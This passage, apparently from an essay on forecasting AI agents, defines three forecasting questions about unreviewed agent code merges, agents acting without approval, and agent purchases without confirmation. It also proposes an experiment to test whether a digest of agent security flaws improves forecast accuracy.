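1. **Will at least 60% of code changes by major coding agents go in without human review in June 2027?** The resolver draws 50 merged pull requests at random for each of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Jules and Claude Code, from public GitHub projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. A change counts as unreviewed if no person other than its author submitted a review before the merge. The answer is the simple average of the six shares. An agent with fewer than 50 eligible changes drops out, and the question is void if fewer than four remain. By the same average, Amplifying's figures for May 2026 give 47%.

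2. **How many of those six agents will act without asking on 1 July 2027?** Two testers each open a new individual account, leave every setting alone, and ask the agent to edit a file in a sample project and run the project's tests. An agent counts if it does both with no request for approval in either tester's trial. An automated safety check does not count as approval. If the testers disagree, a third decides. A discontinued product counts as zero.

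3. **Will a large company let agents buy without confirmation by 31 December 2027?** The answer is yes if Amazon, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI offers all adult US customers a setting that lets an agent choose and pay for physical goods without the customer confirming each purchase. The company's own help pages must describe it. Repeat orders of an item that the customer chose do not count, nor do trials by invitation. Any company that already offers such a setting when the question opens is left out.

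The first question measures behaviour, while the other two measure what vendors allow. None of them depends on a vendor's private data.

The third could also be used to estimate how much a first flaw would change a forecast. Forecasters would give two probabilities for it, one assuming that a CVE appears by 30 June 2027 for a flaw that could make an agent spend money without its user's permission, and one assuming that none does. With the invented figures above, the probabilities would be 67% and 34%. If experienced forecasters instead gave 42% and 39%, that would mean they expect to learn little from the flaw.

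Their opinions could be wrong, so comparing forecast accuracy would be a better test. An organiser could randomly assign forecasters to two groups with the same background evidence and give only one group a monthly digest of agent flaws, coded for tools, credentials and approvals. After a few dozen questions about different products, the organiser would compare the groups' squared errors. This experiment could produce an answer in about a year, well before a monthly series would be long enough for a Granger test.
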